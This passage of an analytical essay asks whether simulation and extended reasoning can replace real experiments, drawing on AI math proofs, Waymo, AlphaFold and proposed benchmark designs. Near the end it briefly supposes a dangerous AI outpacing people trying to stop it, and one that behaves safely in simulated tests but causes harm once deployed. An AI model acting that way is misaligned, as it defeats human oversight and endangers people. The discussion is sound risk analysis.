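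A Lean proof also certifies less than many people assume. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* notes that it can be trusted only if somebody has translated the problem statement correctly. The formal proof may also differ from the written one, as Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) show with an example in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*. They claimed, correctly, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, but justified it with the wrong factors, (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². When they asked GPT-6 Astra to write that argument in Lean, it found the right factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), and returned a valid proof of the claim, which Lean accepted even though the written argument was wrong.

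They found similar differences in the Navier–Stokes work. At one point, the paper limits the size of a function by using four more of its derivatives than appear in the result, whereas the closest Lean proof uses five more. Elsewhere, the Lean version proves a different bound by a different method. Bastounis and colleagues say the Lean code does not verify the paper, but they don't claim the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the code solves the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. One valid proof is enough for the simulation argument, but mathematicians who want to understand the solution also need the written version to be right.

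Later in October, OpenAI announced a proof, for any number of dimensions, of the Kakeya conjecture, which concerns rotating an infinitely thin needle in as little space as possible. It also announced a disproof of a widely believed limit on how fast computers can solve certain problems, and released the model's output for both results. But it is withholding a 1,147-page proof that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe elementary particles, has a sound mathematical basis. A committee of five physicists wants to be convinced of the proof before it is released, so outsiders cannot yet judge it.

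The results with a complete Lean proof are alone strong evidence that thinking could still yield much that people had not yet found. Mathematicians had worked on some of these questions for decades, with the same published literature and no need for experiments. The results are weaker evidence about how much of the success came from long thinking, because a model that starts with better ideas also needs fewer tries. Sutherland, quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems*, advises treating the claims about single prompts as unverified until others can use the model.

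The process was also not closed, because people took part after the model's pretraining on human mathematics, which alone would not have made it open. They gave the model problems, organized the results, and edited at least one paper for readability. OpenAI has not published the prompts, which might contain hints. Infobae reports that two mathematicians who were working on Navier–Stokes, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, accused the company of accessing their data and using their ideas, which OpenAI denies.

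Several mathematicians told *Scientific American* they suspected that the model had come up with some of the problems itself. They doubted that anyone at OpenAI had thought of questions so specialized or so contrary to what experts believed. OpenAI did not answer the magazine's question about this. Sutherland has also asked OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve, which number in the thousands by the company's own count.

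## Which real problems can simulation solve in place of experiment?

A computer can check a mathematical proof, but an engineer's simulation has to predict correctly whether a real rocket will fly. Engineers already use simulation to avoid many experiments, so everyone in this debate agrees that it is useful outside mathematics and games. They disagree about how many of the remaining experiments a better thinker could do without.

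### The simulator has to come from somewhere

Timothy Lee, the journalist behind Understanding AI, accepts that practice in simulation works when the simulation is close enough to reality. He doubts that such practice can make an AI far better than people at most practical work, because someone must first make the simulation accurate, which requires real-world data.

One of his examples is an AI that designs a rocket by building and launching rockets in a simulated world. No computer could simulate a rocket atom by atom, so the simulator has to leave things out, and its designers need to know how rockets fail before they can tell what is safe to leave out. For example, sloshing fuel may push the rocket off course, or somebody may order a part that can't withstand extreme temperatures or forget a step in the pre-launch checklist. Designers who know about a danger can include it in the simulator,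 but they can also just build the rocket to avoid it. If they don't know about it, they will probably neither simulate it nor design the rocket to avoid it.

More computing would solve part of this problem. A simulator that models fuel as a moving liquid will show it sloshing even if nobody anticipated that, and a machine with unlimited simulation would have less reason to leave out such details. But it could not use simulation to predict which part somebody will order by mistake.

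Lee's example of an AI that plans an invasion of Taiwan has another difficulty besides the missing facts about troops and weapons. An army can't carry out a series of practice invasions and compare each one with its simulation. War games may still be useful, but their designers have little to check them against.

Isaac King, the reader who compared the laws of physics to the rules of chess, is more optimistic than Lee. In a comment on an earlier Understanding AI article, King notes that a chess player has about 35 moves to choose from on average, while the observable universe contains about 10⁸⁰ particles. King thinks this difference matters less than it seems, because chess is also far too big to search completely. Looking ahead five moves by each player means considering 35¹⁰ sequences, or nearly three million billion, and programs became good at chess by ignoring almost all of them. Hidden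 information doesn't make planning impossible either, because a planner can give a probability to each thing the opponent might do and choose the action with the best expected result.

King accepts that nobody could program the laws of physics into a computer and calculate from them what a person will do. King instead proposes that a neural network learn from the results of a huge number of experiments and find its own shortcuts. King mentions the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator that produces more than a million gigabytes a day, as a possible source of data. Another reader objects that AI can predict the shape of a protein but not how proteins interact to build a single cell, which is still a long way from predicting human behavior.

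A network that learns from experiments also needs someone to run them first. In a later reply on Understanding AI, a writer who appears to be King agrees that even a superintelligence "will certainly still need external data" for its simulations. The writer still disagrees with Lee about how much better than ours those simulations could be with the same data.

Some readers of Understanding AI argued about whether the number of physical tests could ever fall to zero. A skeptic thought engineers would always need some, partly because the simulated rocket may differ from the one on the launch pad, for example if a supplier gave the wrong specifications for a part. Another reader replied that engineers get even new skyscraper designs right the first time, using simulations and what people learned from earlier buildings. If good planning can reduce the number of tests to one, this reader saw no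 reason why it couldn't eliminate the last one. An AI could catch the supplier's error by inspecting the part, but inspection requires measurement, which a closed system can't do.

### Twenty billion simulated miles

Lee's main example is Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. The company said that by 2021 its software had driven 20 million miles on real roads and 20 billion in simulation. The simulated miles were about 25,000 times what a typical American drives in a lifetime. When Lee wrote his article, Waymo's cars crashed much less often than the average human driver. But unusual traffic patterns sometimes confused them, they had trouble following directions from police officers and firefighters, and they did not carry passengers on freeways. Lee thought these situations were hard to practice because they depend on people. To accurately simulate an officer directing traffic, a computer would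 have to simulate the officer's brain.

Waymo has since grown to more than 4,000 cars in 15 American cities, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, reports 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September 2026.

By the end of June, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and the company publishes a comparison of their crashes with those of human drivers in the same areas. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) describes a separate comparison by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research group, using about 50 million miles from 2021 to 2024.

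| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury (Waymo's figures) | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Serious injury or death (Waymo's figures) | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| All crashes (the Institute's figures) | 1.28 | 4.06 |

The Institute found that Waymo's crash rate in Austin was 4 percent higher than that of human drivers, as Clubic also reports. Overall, both comparisons strongly favor Waymo. They don't show that it is superhuman in the sense of beating the best drivers, because the average human driver is sometimes drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) cites some critics who think the figures mainly show how well automatic emergency braking works. Waymo's own comparison also leaves out freeways.

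Waymo did start using freeways, but in November 2026 California banned its cars from the state's freeways after several entered active construction zones. Waymo then stopped using freeways nationwide and issued two recalls, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. One recall was for entering closed freeway lanes, and the other was for intersections where police or other emergency workers direct traffic. The second followed a crash in which a car had obeyed an officer until something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Both problems are similar to the weaknesses that Lee described.

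In another incident, a Waymo car tried to pass a rolling roadblock, in which a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. In *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, Hogan recalls that he was also confused the first time he saw one, after moving to California. He had no practice with roadblocks, simulated or real, but he knew enough about police officers to guess that he should slow down and stay behind.

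Waymo has also improved its simulator. Waymo (2026) describes a new world model built on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo's model produces camera images and the distance measurements that its cars get from lasers. Engineers can change the weather in a recorded drive, add other cars, or test whether the software could safely have gone ahead instead of yielding. They can also create scenes that no Waymo car has recorded, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

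Waymo's cars can practice in simulation with elephants they have never met, so a closed system with a large enough video library could prepare for many things outside its own experience. But people had to film real elephants first, and Waymo says its simulations are most realistic when they start from actual footage. All of the company's results come from a system that keeps collecting data on real roads, so they don't show how well it would drive if it had only practiced in simulation.

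### Fifty particles

King's comparison with chess would be closer if a computer could apply the laws of physics directly. It can do so for a few particles, but in quantum mechanics, the theory that describes matter at the smallest scale, the computing resources needed for an exact description grow exponentially with the number of particles.

If particles can each be in one of two states, "up" or "down", three of them have eight possible combinations and *n* of them have 2ⁿ. Quantum particles can be in a mixture of all the combinations at once, and they can be linked so that no separate description of each one is complete. An exact description therefore needs a number for every combination, whereas we can describe *n* coins with only *n* facts, heads or tails for each.

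| Particles | Numbers needed | Memory at 16 bytes per number |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 16 kilobytes |
| 30 | about 10⁹ | 17 gigabytes |
| 50 | about 10¹⁵ | 18 million gigabytes |
| 100 | about 10³⁰ | 2 × 10²² gigabytes |

The memory needed to simulate a quantum system exactly doubles with each additional particle, so a computer with twice the memory can handle just one more. A laptop can handle 30 particles, 50 would strain the largest supercomputers, and no computer on Earth could store the description of 100. A grain of salt, with roughly 10¹⁸ atoms, is far beyond this limit.

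A commenter in the discussion of Ruthenis's *Hands-On Experience Is Not Magic* concluded that, for anything large, it takes fewer resources to build the thing and observe what happens than to simulate it. The commenter expects that large quantum computers, which use quantum particles to do their calculations, will eventually make some of these simulations manageable. A machine with unlimited computing could manage all of them, given the starting state.

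### Why rough models often work

We rarely need an exact description. Distant particles usually have little effect on each other, and the details of their motion tend to average out. Another commenter on Ruthenis's essay notes that we could in principle calculate the orbits of the planets from quantum mechanics, but Newton's laws give the answer with far less work. The commenter adds that rocket engines, stock markets and politics are harder to simplify, and that most experiments in such fields are done to find a simpler model that works at all.

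Airflow, for example, simplifies fairly well. Engineers treat air as a continuous fluid and ignore its molecules. Tracking every small swirl usually takes too much computation, so they replace the swirls with formulas for their average effect. One widely used set of formulas contains five constants, which researchers chose to match the results of experiments.

Engineers check part of such a simulation by running it again in finer detail. They divide the space around a wing into small cells and calculate the flow from cell to cell. If halving the width of the cells cuts the error to a quarter, which is typical of many methods, then

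exact answer ≈ fine answer + (fine answer − coarse answer)/3

For example, if the simulated drag is 105 units with wide cells and 102 with narrow ones, the equations probably imply a drag of about 101. A closed system could do this check alone, and with unlimited computing it could make the cells arbitrarily small.

But the check only shows what the equations predict. If one of the five constants is wrong for a new kind of wing, the result will settle on the wrong drag however small the cells are. To find that error, engineers have to compare the simulation with measurements of a real wing. A closed system could use old measurements, which might be enough if the new wing resembled the wings already measured. It could also simulate the small swirls directly, without the constants. Unlimited computing could therefore replace some measurements when we understand the underlying physics and know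 the object's shape.

### Hands, wings and proteins

People have used computers to replace experiments in many fields, with very different amounts of measurement behind them.

| Problem | Measurements available beforehand | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a Rubik's Cube with a robot hand | Approximate properties of one hand and one cube | The hand solved the hardest scrambles 20% of the time |
| Designing an aircraft wing | A century of wind-tunnel and flight data | Boeing tested 11 wing designs in wind tunnels for the 787, compared with 77 for the older 767 |
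| Predicting a protein's shape | About 170,000 measured shapes | Many predictions were about as accurate as measurements |

OpenAI trained the robot hand in 2019. The simulation was not very accurate, because friction and the stretching of the hand's tendons are hard to model. So the researchers randomly varied the size of the cube, the friction and many other properties, over wider ranges as the software improved. The software had to learn movements that worked in all these simulated worlds, and the real world was similar enough to them. The software practiced for the equivalent of about 13,000 years. A standard program worked out which faces to turn, so the software only had to control the fingers.

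This is encouraging for the simulation argument, because the software learned a difficult physical skill without practicing on the real hand. The method works when one way of acting succeeds across the whole range of possibilities. It would help less with a drug that cures patients if their livers work one way and poisons them if they work another, since no dose is right in both cases. The hand was also far from superhuman. It succeeded only about 60 percent of the time even with easier scrambles, and many people can solve the cube one-handed in under a minute.

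Aircraft designers relied on experiments from the beginning. In 1901, after their gliders produced much less lift than published figures implied, the Wright brothers built a wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 small model wings. They found that a number engineers had used for more than a century to calculate lift was about 50 percent too high. Someone who designed an airplane from the published figures alone would have made the wings too small.

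Designers today have better data, and they have checked their programs against decades of tests. They can try thousands of wing shapes on a computer and build only the most promising ones. Simulation has therefore replaced most wind-tunnel tests of new wings, but not all of them, and it hasn't replaced tests of finished aircraft. In 2009, a ground test revealed a weakness where the 787's wings join its body, and Boeing had to postpone the first flight to reinforce the structure.

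Proteins are long chains of smaller molecules that fold into complicated shapes, and a protein's shape largely determines what it does. Physicists have known the laws that govern its atoms for about a century, but for most proteins nobody could calculate the shape from those laws. AlphaFold, a DeepMind program, made the breakthrough in 2020 by learning from measured shapes and the sequences of related proteins, not by simulating the folding. In a contest to predict shapes that laboratories had measured but not yet published, its median score was 92 out of 100, where about 90 counts as comparable with a measurement.

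Both sides use AlphaFold as an example. Ruthenis points out that the data were available to everyone, so they must already have contained enough information for a program to find the answer, though people had failed to. A reader at Understanding AI replies to such optimism that AlphaFold succeeded because the data existed, and that the data for most future systems don't. Both are right about AlphaFold. Scientists had spent about fifty years measuring protein shapes one at a time, and nobody had learned all they could from the results. This is probably the best evidence so far that a machine can find new facts in an empirical domain by processing old measurements. But drug researchers need to know much more than a protein's shape, and we have no comparable collection of measurements for most of the rest.

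The same test applies to any claim that an AI has made a discovery in biology. Suppose a laboratory studies an enzyme (a protein that speeds up chemical reactions) for several years and gives its findings to an AI, which works out what the enzyme does. The AI's success would be good evidence for the simulation argument only if the findings already implied the answer and the laboratory had missed it.

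### Kelly's case against "thinkism"

If simulation can't replace every experiment, an AI will have to wait for some results. This is the main point of Kelly's 2008 essay *Thinkism*, on his website The Technium. "Thinkism" is his name for the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems. He imagines that a smarter-than-human AI appears on February 12, 2045, and predicts that "not much" will happen the next day.

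Kelly gives two reasons. First, we lack the data. He thinks no intelligence could discover how cells age by reading and thinking about all the existing literature, and that physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about subatomic particles without a collider. Second, collecting data takes time. A cell's metabolism runs at its own speed, so an experiment on aging may last for years, however quickly the experimenter thinks. He expects that people will one day run very fast simulations of cells, but they will still have to test them against real cells, at the speed of real cells.

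He overstates the first reason, because Einstein and AlphaFold both got new results from old data. The second is harder to avoid. A reader of Kelly's republished essay objected that scientists already experiment on detailed computer models, which makes experimenting and thinking the same thing, but conceded that such models won't cover everything.

The fullest reply is *Think Twice* (2013), which argues that a better thinker would need fewer experiments and could do them faster. To support the first claim, it lists inventions that people could have made much earlier. Ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as we know nobody flew one until 1783. Around 100 BC, Greek craftsmen built the Antikythera mechanism, a bronze device with about 30 gears that showed the positions of the sun, moon and planets. Nobody made anything as complex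 again for more than 1,400 years. These examples support the view that people overlook good ideas, but we can't tell how many failed balloons an ancient inventor would have needed before one flew.

The essay also describes a study in which half the participants recognized Napoleon in a picture of only 6 by 7 pixels, which contains about 168 bits of information. *Think Twice* suggests that scientific breakthroughs may likewise need less data than we assume. But the participants already knew what Napoleon looked like. Picking one face out of a million familiar ones takes only about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million, and nobody could have drawn Napoleon from those pixels without having seen him. A little new data can reveal a lot to someone who already has a lot of old data, as an AI with a good library would.

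On the second point, *Think Twice* proposes doing experiments faster, making them smaller and more efficient, running many in parallel, and choosing the most useful ones. One laboratory robot could already test 1,536 chemical compounds at once. These are good answers to Kelly, but most apply to an AI that acts in the world. Simulation by itself can help choose experiments, and the essay says that real experiments will be necessary to confirm what models predict.

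### How much time experiments take

A simple formula shows what this disagreement means for the speed of progress. Suppose a project needs *A* days of human thinking and *N* experiments that last *t* days each. If a machine thinks *s* times as fast as people and can run *k* experiments at once, the project takes about

*A*/*s* + *Nt*/*k*

days. With unlimited thinking speed the first part disappears, and only the experiments remain.

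If a project needs 1,000 one-week experiments and the laboratory can run ten at a time, the experiments take 100 weeks. *Think Twice* suggests that a higher intelligence might learn as much from ten experiments as a lesser one from a thousand. Those ten could be run together in one week, or in ten weeks if each depended on the result of the one before. But if the project needed a five-year trial to find out whether a treatment slows aging, choosing experiments more cleverly would not shorten the trial.

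A commenter on Ruthenis's essay said the disagreement was about whether a superintelligence could compress 500 years of research into five weeks or 50 years. The same technology might result either way, but people would have far more time to respond if it took 50 years.

Experiments also make progress more visible, because they require equipment, materials and, for now, usually people to carry them out. Critics of the idea of a sudden AI catastrophe argue that a system would need many rounds of trial and error to develop a dangerous new technology, and that people would have many opportunities to notice and stop it. If they are right, society has some protection even if no one has solved the problem of controlling AI.

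### Can reasoning replace experience?

Ruthenis thinks people rely too much on this protection. He argues that practical experience is useful only because it shows us how something works, and anyone who already knows that can reason out what to do. A person who had forgotten tic-tac-toe and reread the rules would see without any practice games that the center is a good place to start. In his view, we learn by doing because it usually takes less effort and because our habits work faster than our deliberate reasoning. A superintelligence would be better at deliberate reasoning, so it could do more of its learning in advance.

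This argument is convincing for games, where a player can learn everything from the rules. In an empirical domain, critics and supporters disagree about whether a system could know how things work without experiments. Ruthenis partly concedes the critics' point in the discussion. He says that engineers could build a working rocket on the first try without full-sized prototypes, because they could learn the relevant physics from smaller experiments, some of them not involving rockets. So he is arguing for fewer and different experiments, but not always for none.

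One critic in the same discussion argued that no intelligence could play an unfamiliar pinball table expertly after seeing only a photograph, because wear and small irregularities make each table different. But it could learn what it needed by watching the ball cross the table from several directions, without thousands of practice games. Ruthenis replied that designing new technology may be easier in one respect, because the laws of physics leave traces in everything we observe, whereas a table's dents affect only that table. Another critic objected that drug companies have all the published chemistry and already use AI to choose promising molecules, yet most of the molecules still fail in testing. The difficulty there is less with the general laws than with the particular body, which resembles the pinball table.

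The need for experiments therefore protects us more in some fields than in others. It protects us most where a project requires slow trials on living things or large machines, and least in software, where a system can write, run and correct a program entirely inside a computer. As a reader of Understanding AI pointed out, a dangerous system could also succeed without eliminating tests, if it needed few enough and ran them quickly enough to stay ahead of the people trying to respond. And its experiments would reveal it only if people were paying attention and understood what the experiments were for.

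The limits of simulation also affect AI safety testing. Developers often test a system in a simulated environment before they let it act in the world. Another reader of Understanding AI noted that a system could behave safely in the simulation and still cause harm afterwards, because the simulation lacked something its developers had not thought to include.

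## What evidence would tell the two views apart?

Both sides accept that a closed system would stop getting better at predicting the world once it had worked out everything its records imply. They disagree about whether that limit is far beyond the best humans or close to them, and whether a machine could reach it. Researchers could test this by freezing a system's data, letting it simulate ten and then a hundred times as much, and seeing where its results level off.

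The two views predict different results only for some kinds of problem:

| Kind of problem | Simulation argument | Near-limit objection | Can it tell them apart? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact rules (Go) | Far past the best humans | The same, now that programs have done it | No |
| Answers a computer can check (mathematics) | Past the best humans | Early plateau, though some critics make an exception | Yes |
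| Hard to work out, but with rich records (protein shapes) | Past the best humans | Early plateau near the best humans | Yes |
| Human affairs (elections, wars) | Past the best forecasters, then a plateau | Early plateau near the best forecasters | Yes |
| Facts the records leave open (whether a new compound harms the liver) | Early plateau | Early plateau | No |
| Chaotic systems far ahead (the weather on a day next month) | Early plateau | Early plateau | No |

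Recent proofs already count against critics who make no exception for mathematics. The two middle rows matter most because the records there may imply much more than anyone has noticed.

### Changing one thing at a time

An automated laboratory could make new alloys and measure whether they crack under a given load. Researchers would first take a system that has read everything published about alloys and close it to new data. The laboratory would then make 4,000 alloys that nobody has made before, and the system would predict which ones will crack. It couldn't have seen the answers, because they didn't exist when researchers closed it.

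The researchers repeat the test while changing three things separately:

- They let the system do 1, 100 or 10,000 units of simulation per question.
- They give it either a rough or an accurate simulator of how metal cracks.
- They give it either no new data or measurements of several hundred other new alloys.

Researchers can't easily change the simulator's fidelity without also changing the data. If they improve a simulator by fitting it to recent tests, they are adding new data. They can avoid this by starting with a good simulator and making it worse, for example by dividing the metal into coarser cells.

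Human specialists also have to answer the questions, using the same records, ordinary computers and as much time as they want. Without that comparison, a high score might mean only that the questions were easy.

Weather researchers separate the effect of better observations from that of better software and faster computers by running one frozen version of their forecasting software on each year's observations. In the Northern Hemisphere, its forecasts have improved much less since 1980 than the forecasts people used, so most of the progress there came from software and computers. But people improved the software partly by comparing its forecasts with real weather, which a closed system could not do.

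### An example with invented scores

Suppose the best specialists predict 60 percent of the alloys correctly. The scores in this table are invented, and the simulator is the same throughout.

| Invented system | Data | 1 unit | 100 units | 10,000 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short of data | Frozen | 55% | 62% | 63% |
| Short of data | New measurements | 60% | 72% | 78% |
| Extra simulation useless | Frozen | 55% | 62% | 63% |
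| Extra simulation useless | New measurements | 63% | 70% | 71% |
| Simulation keeps helping | Frozen | 55% | 68% | 80% |

When the data is frozen, the system that is short of data and the one that gets nothing from extra simulation both level off at 63 percent, so nobody could tell from the scores why either one stopped improving.

New measurements tell the two systems apart. For the system that was short of data, going from 100 to 10,000 units added 1 point before the new measurements and 6 points after, so its simulations were useful but had been limited by a lack of data. The other system also improved with the new measurements, by 8 points at every level, but going from 100 to 10,000 units still added only 1 point.

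The difference between 6 points and 1 point could be due to chance. If the four scores used to calculate it vary independently, its typical random error is about 3 points with 1,000 alloys and 1.5 points with 4,000, so the laboratory would need 4,000.

The researchers could also test this without new data by adding questions whose answers can be worked out from the frozen records, but only through a long calculation. If more simulation doesn't help with these questions, the system is simulating badly. If the system answers nearly all of them but still can't predict which alloys will crack, the records probably don't contain enough information.

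Either plateau would count against the simulation argument in this field, since neither system got far past the specialists on frozen data. The plateau of the system that was short of data would support critics who say we lack measurements. The other plateau would support the claim that more simulation adds little, but less firmly, because somebody might still invent a better way to simulate.

If the accurate simulator also raised the frozen-data score from 63 to, say, 75 percent, then the rough simulator was partly limiting the score. Supporters could count the gain as evidence for their view only if a closed system could have made the same improvement to the simulator alone, by computing in finer detail.

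### Models that stop in 1911 or 1930

Researchers could use many historical discoveries as hidden answers. In February 2026, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* quotes him as saying that a system that could do this would be artificial general intelligence (AGI).

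The choice of cutoff year matters a great deal. Einstein connected gravity with acceleration in 1907 and published a calculation of how gravity bends starlight in 1911. An AI trained on everything up to 1911 would start with both ideas, but one trained only up to 1906 would have to find them.

Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that a language model would fail at this step. He distinguishes *abduction*, which proposes a new explanation, from deduction, which draws conclusions from premises, and induction, which finds general rules in many examples. Einstein had too little data for induction, and nobody can deduce a theory's starting assumptions. Zahavy accepts that a modern model could plausibly do the deductions if given Einstein's assumptions, but thinks no amount of computing power would let it come up with them. His proposed remedy is a physically consistent world model, so he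 isn't rejecting simulation.

To run such a test, researchers need a model that doesn't know what happened next. *Time Machine Experiments* (2026) notes that telling a modern model to pretend it doesn't know is unreliable. *Forecasting With LLMs* (2026) describes a partial remedy, in which researchers amplify patterns in a model's internal activity that accompany awareness of the date. The model then relies less on what it remembers about later events. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) concludes that only training from scratch on texts of the period guarantees that no later ideas get in. Its example model, trained on books from 1880 to 1914, produced text that was free of later ideas but less fluent and coherent than real texts of the time.

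Even that guarantee depends on dating the training texts correctly. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes talkie, a model with 13 billion weights trained on English texts from before 1931. The researchers filtered the texts for anachronisms, but talkie could still give some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Later information can get in when, for example, a 1960 edition of a 1925 book has an updated preface, according to The Decoder's *Here is what an LLM that knows nothing after 1930 thinks*.

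Researchers can test whether text from after a model's cutoff has leaked into its training data. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) does this with 2,344 historical events from 1700 to 2025. It measures the probability the model assigns to each event's description and date, and also asks the model about the event directly. The probability should be lower for events after the cutoff, and a correct answer about one of those events suggests a leak.

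Levine and colleagues tried a similar measurement with nearly 5,000 events. Talkie's surprise rose after 1930, especially for events in the 1950s and 1960s, and then leveled off. The researchers also suggest testing whether models like Talkie can arrive at later inventions, such as the helicopter Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines in Turing's 1936 paper.

So far, models trained on pre-1931 text have written only a few correct programs, even when researchers showed them examples of code and gave them 100 tries at each problem. All were one-line programs or small changes to the examples. In the best case, researchers gave talkie a program that encoded a message by shifting each letter forward, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus.

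*AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* (Zhang, 2026) describes a test closer to the one Hassabis proposed. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model on data from before 1900 and prompted it with a description of the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. One of its answers described light as breaking up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. The model mostly failed, even though Hla had also given it Einstein's elevator thought experiment, a large hint toward general relativity.

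These failures are weak evidence for the near-limit objection, because none of the models was close to human-level. Old texts are scarce and hard to scan. Levine and colleagues found that a model trained on ordinary machine transcriptions learned only 30 percent as efficiently as one trained on human transcriptions. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70 percent. They estimate they could collect over a trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), enough to train a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT. With current methods, there may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a human-level AI.

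Model size is also separate from the amount of simulation. A direct test of simulation could let a model like talkie think for a minute, a day or a month about what might follow 1930, and then measure how surprising later events are to it. If longer thought made real events less surprising than invented ones of the same kind, the model would have worked out something about the future from old records.

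Testing an AI on a simulated world avoids the shortage of old texts. Zhang reports that the computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gave an AI many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws, hoping it would find the law of gravity. It produced different, incorrect laws for different systems. A shortage of data probably wasn't the problem, since Newton found the law from observations of one real planetary system.

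Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of the AI company Hugging Face, suggested testing a model on a recent discovery that it should not know yet. Researchers could then use the strongest current models. But scientists often discuss a discovery in talks and drafts long before they publish it, so the model's training data may contain hints even if it was collected before publication.

### Forecasting the news

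Forecasting the news is easier to set up as a test, because new outcomes keep arriving. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Forecast-Dojo*, had 12 models forecast 230 events at several dates before each outcome. Some forecasts used no outside material, and others used an archive of news published by the forecast date. With news, the average Brier score improved from 0.670 in the first third of an event's history to 0.606 in the last third (lower is better). Without news, forecasts did not improve as the events approached.

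So new information helped, as both sides would expect. Every model still did worse than Polymarket, a prediction market where people bet on the outcomes. The best model scored 0.546 and the market 0.498 (lower is better). We can't tell how much of that gap comes from reasoning, because traders could use information that wasn't in the archive. Ye and colleagues also did not vary how long the models thought.

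*Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) found that giving models more news sometimes made their forecasts worse, for example because the models put too much weight on rumors or the latest events. A small gain from new data in the alloy experiment could therefore mean that the system used the data badly.

*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to varying only the amount of thinking. Its agents forecast 330 events between January and March 2026 while reading an archive that gained new articles each day. The best agent, GPT 5.5, finished with 25 percent of its top answers correct on questions without listed options. Its performance improved when the researchers raised its reasoning effort, but leveled off after the "high" setting.

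The agents had probably not used up the information in their archive, although their results look like the early plateau that critics predict. When Goel and colleagues gave several weaker models better instructions, memory tools and ways of organizing their work, the models' forecasts improved a lot with the same news. GPT 5.5 was also overconfident. In 27 percent of its wrong final predictions, it gave the wrong answer a probability of at least 50 percent.

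An agent on a higher reasoning setting can read more articles as well as think longer, so changing the setting doesn't isolate the effect of thinking. A cleaner test would use only the forecasts for the first day, when the archive contained about 7.1 million articles and nothing new had arrived. Each agent would receive the same few hundred articles and think about them for between a minute and a week, without reading any others. Human forecasters could do the same.

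### Giving people more time

If human imagination is near its limit, experts should also gain little from extra time. Chess experts do gain, at least from a few extra minutes. In *The Role of Intuition and Deliberative Thinking in Experts' Superior Tactical Decision-Making* (2012), Jerad Moxley and colleagues compared the moves players first preferred with those they chose after deliberating. Experts and weaker players both chose better moves after deliberating, whether the position was easy or hard.

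Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst (2003) found a similar effect in *Visualization, Pattern Recognition, and Forward Search*, using games by 23 grandmasters. The grandmasters made more and larger blunders in fast games than in slow ones. They did no worse in fast games played without seeing the board than in fast games where they could see it, which suggests that time limited them more than the effort of picturing the pieces.

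Guessing quantities gives the opposite result. Dennie van Dolder and Martijn van den Assem (2018) analyzed 1.2 million entries from three guessing contests in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. Averaging several guesses by one person improved accuracy, especially when time had passed between them. But averaging many guesses by one person was barely better than averaging two guesses by different people.

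A simple model shows what this means. Suppose each guess contains an error that stays with the person, with variance *B*, and a random error that changes every time, with variance *V*. The average squared errors are then

*n* guesses by one person: *B* + *V*/*n*

two guesses by different people: (*B* + *V*)/2

As *n* grows, the first approaches *B*. If *B* is about equal to the second, it must also be about equal to *V*, so further guesses could not remove roughly half of the squared error in a single guess. This supports the near-limit objection for repeated guessing. It is weaker evidence about careful reasoning, since a contestant who measured the container and calculated its volume might remove much of the remaining error.

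Chess offers a small test of what happens when people get a simulator. In 1998, Garry Kasparov and Veselin Topalov drew a six-game match 3–3 when both could consult a computer program. A month earlier, without computers, Kasparov had beaten him 4–0. Kasparov later wrote that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating. If so, a shortage of simulation had been holding Topalov back, though ten games is a small sample and the program also evaluated positions.

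A longer experiment could test the near-limit objection without any AI. Groups of specialists would get the same sealed records and either a day, a month or a year to make predictions. Half of each group would also get a simulator built only from those records. If specialists given a year predicted no better than those given a month, but the simulator still improved predictions, then the specialists were limited by their imagination rather than a lack of data.

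### How a result could mislead

Each of these tests could give the wrong answer for several reasons:

- Leaked answers can look like the benefits of simulation. A model that has half-forgotten a later discovery may need to think for a long time to recover it, so its score would rise with thinking time exactly as supporters predict.
- A human-made verifier can supply part of the answer. A judge who already knows general relativity and picks the closest of 10,000 proposed theories adds up to 13 bits of information, since 2¹³ is about 8,000.
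- Extra data can arrive along with extra thinking, through a web search or through feedback. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports separate results with and without feedback on a model's scores, which makes this easier to see.
- Speed can look like quality, so researchers should compare the levels at which the system and the specialists stop improving.
- A plateau can come from the method. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* found that the gains from more computing differed sharply between tests, and warns that a small gain doesn't rule out larger ones with other tools or another way of dividing up the computing.

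### What each side would have to concede

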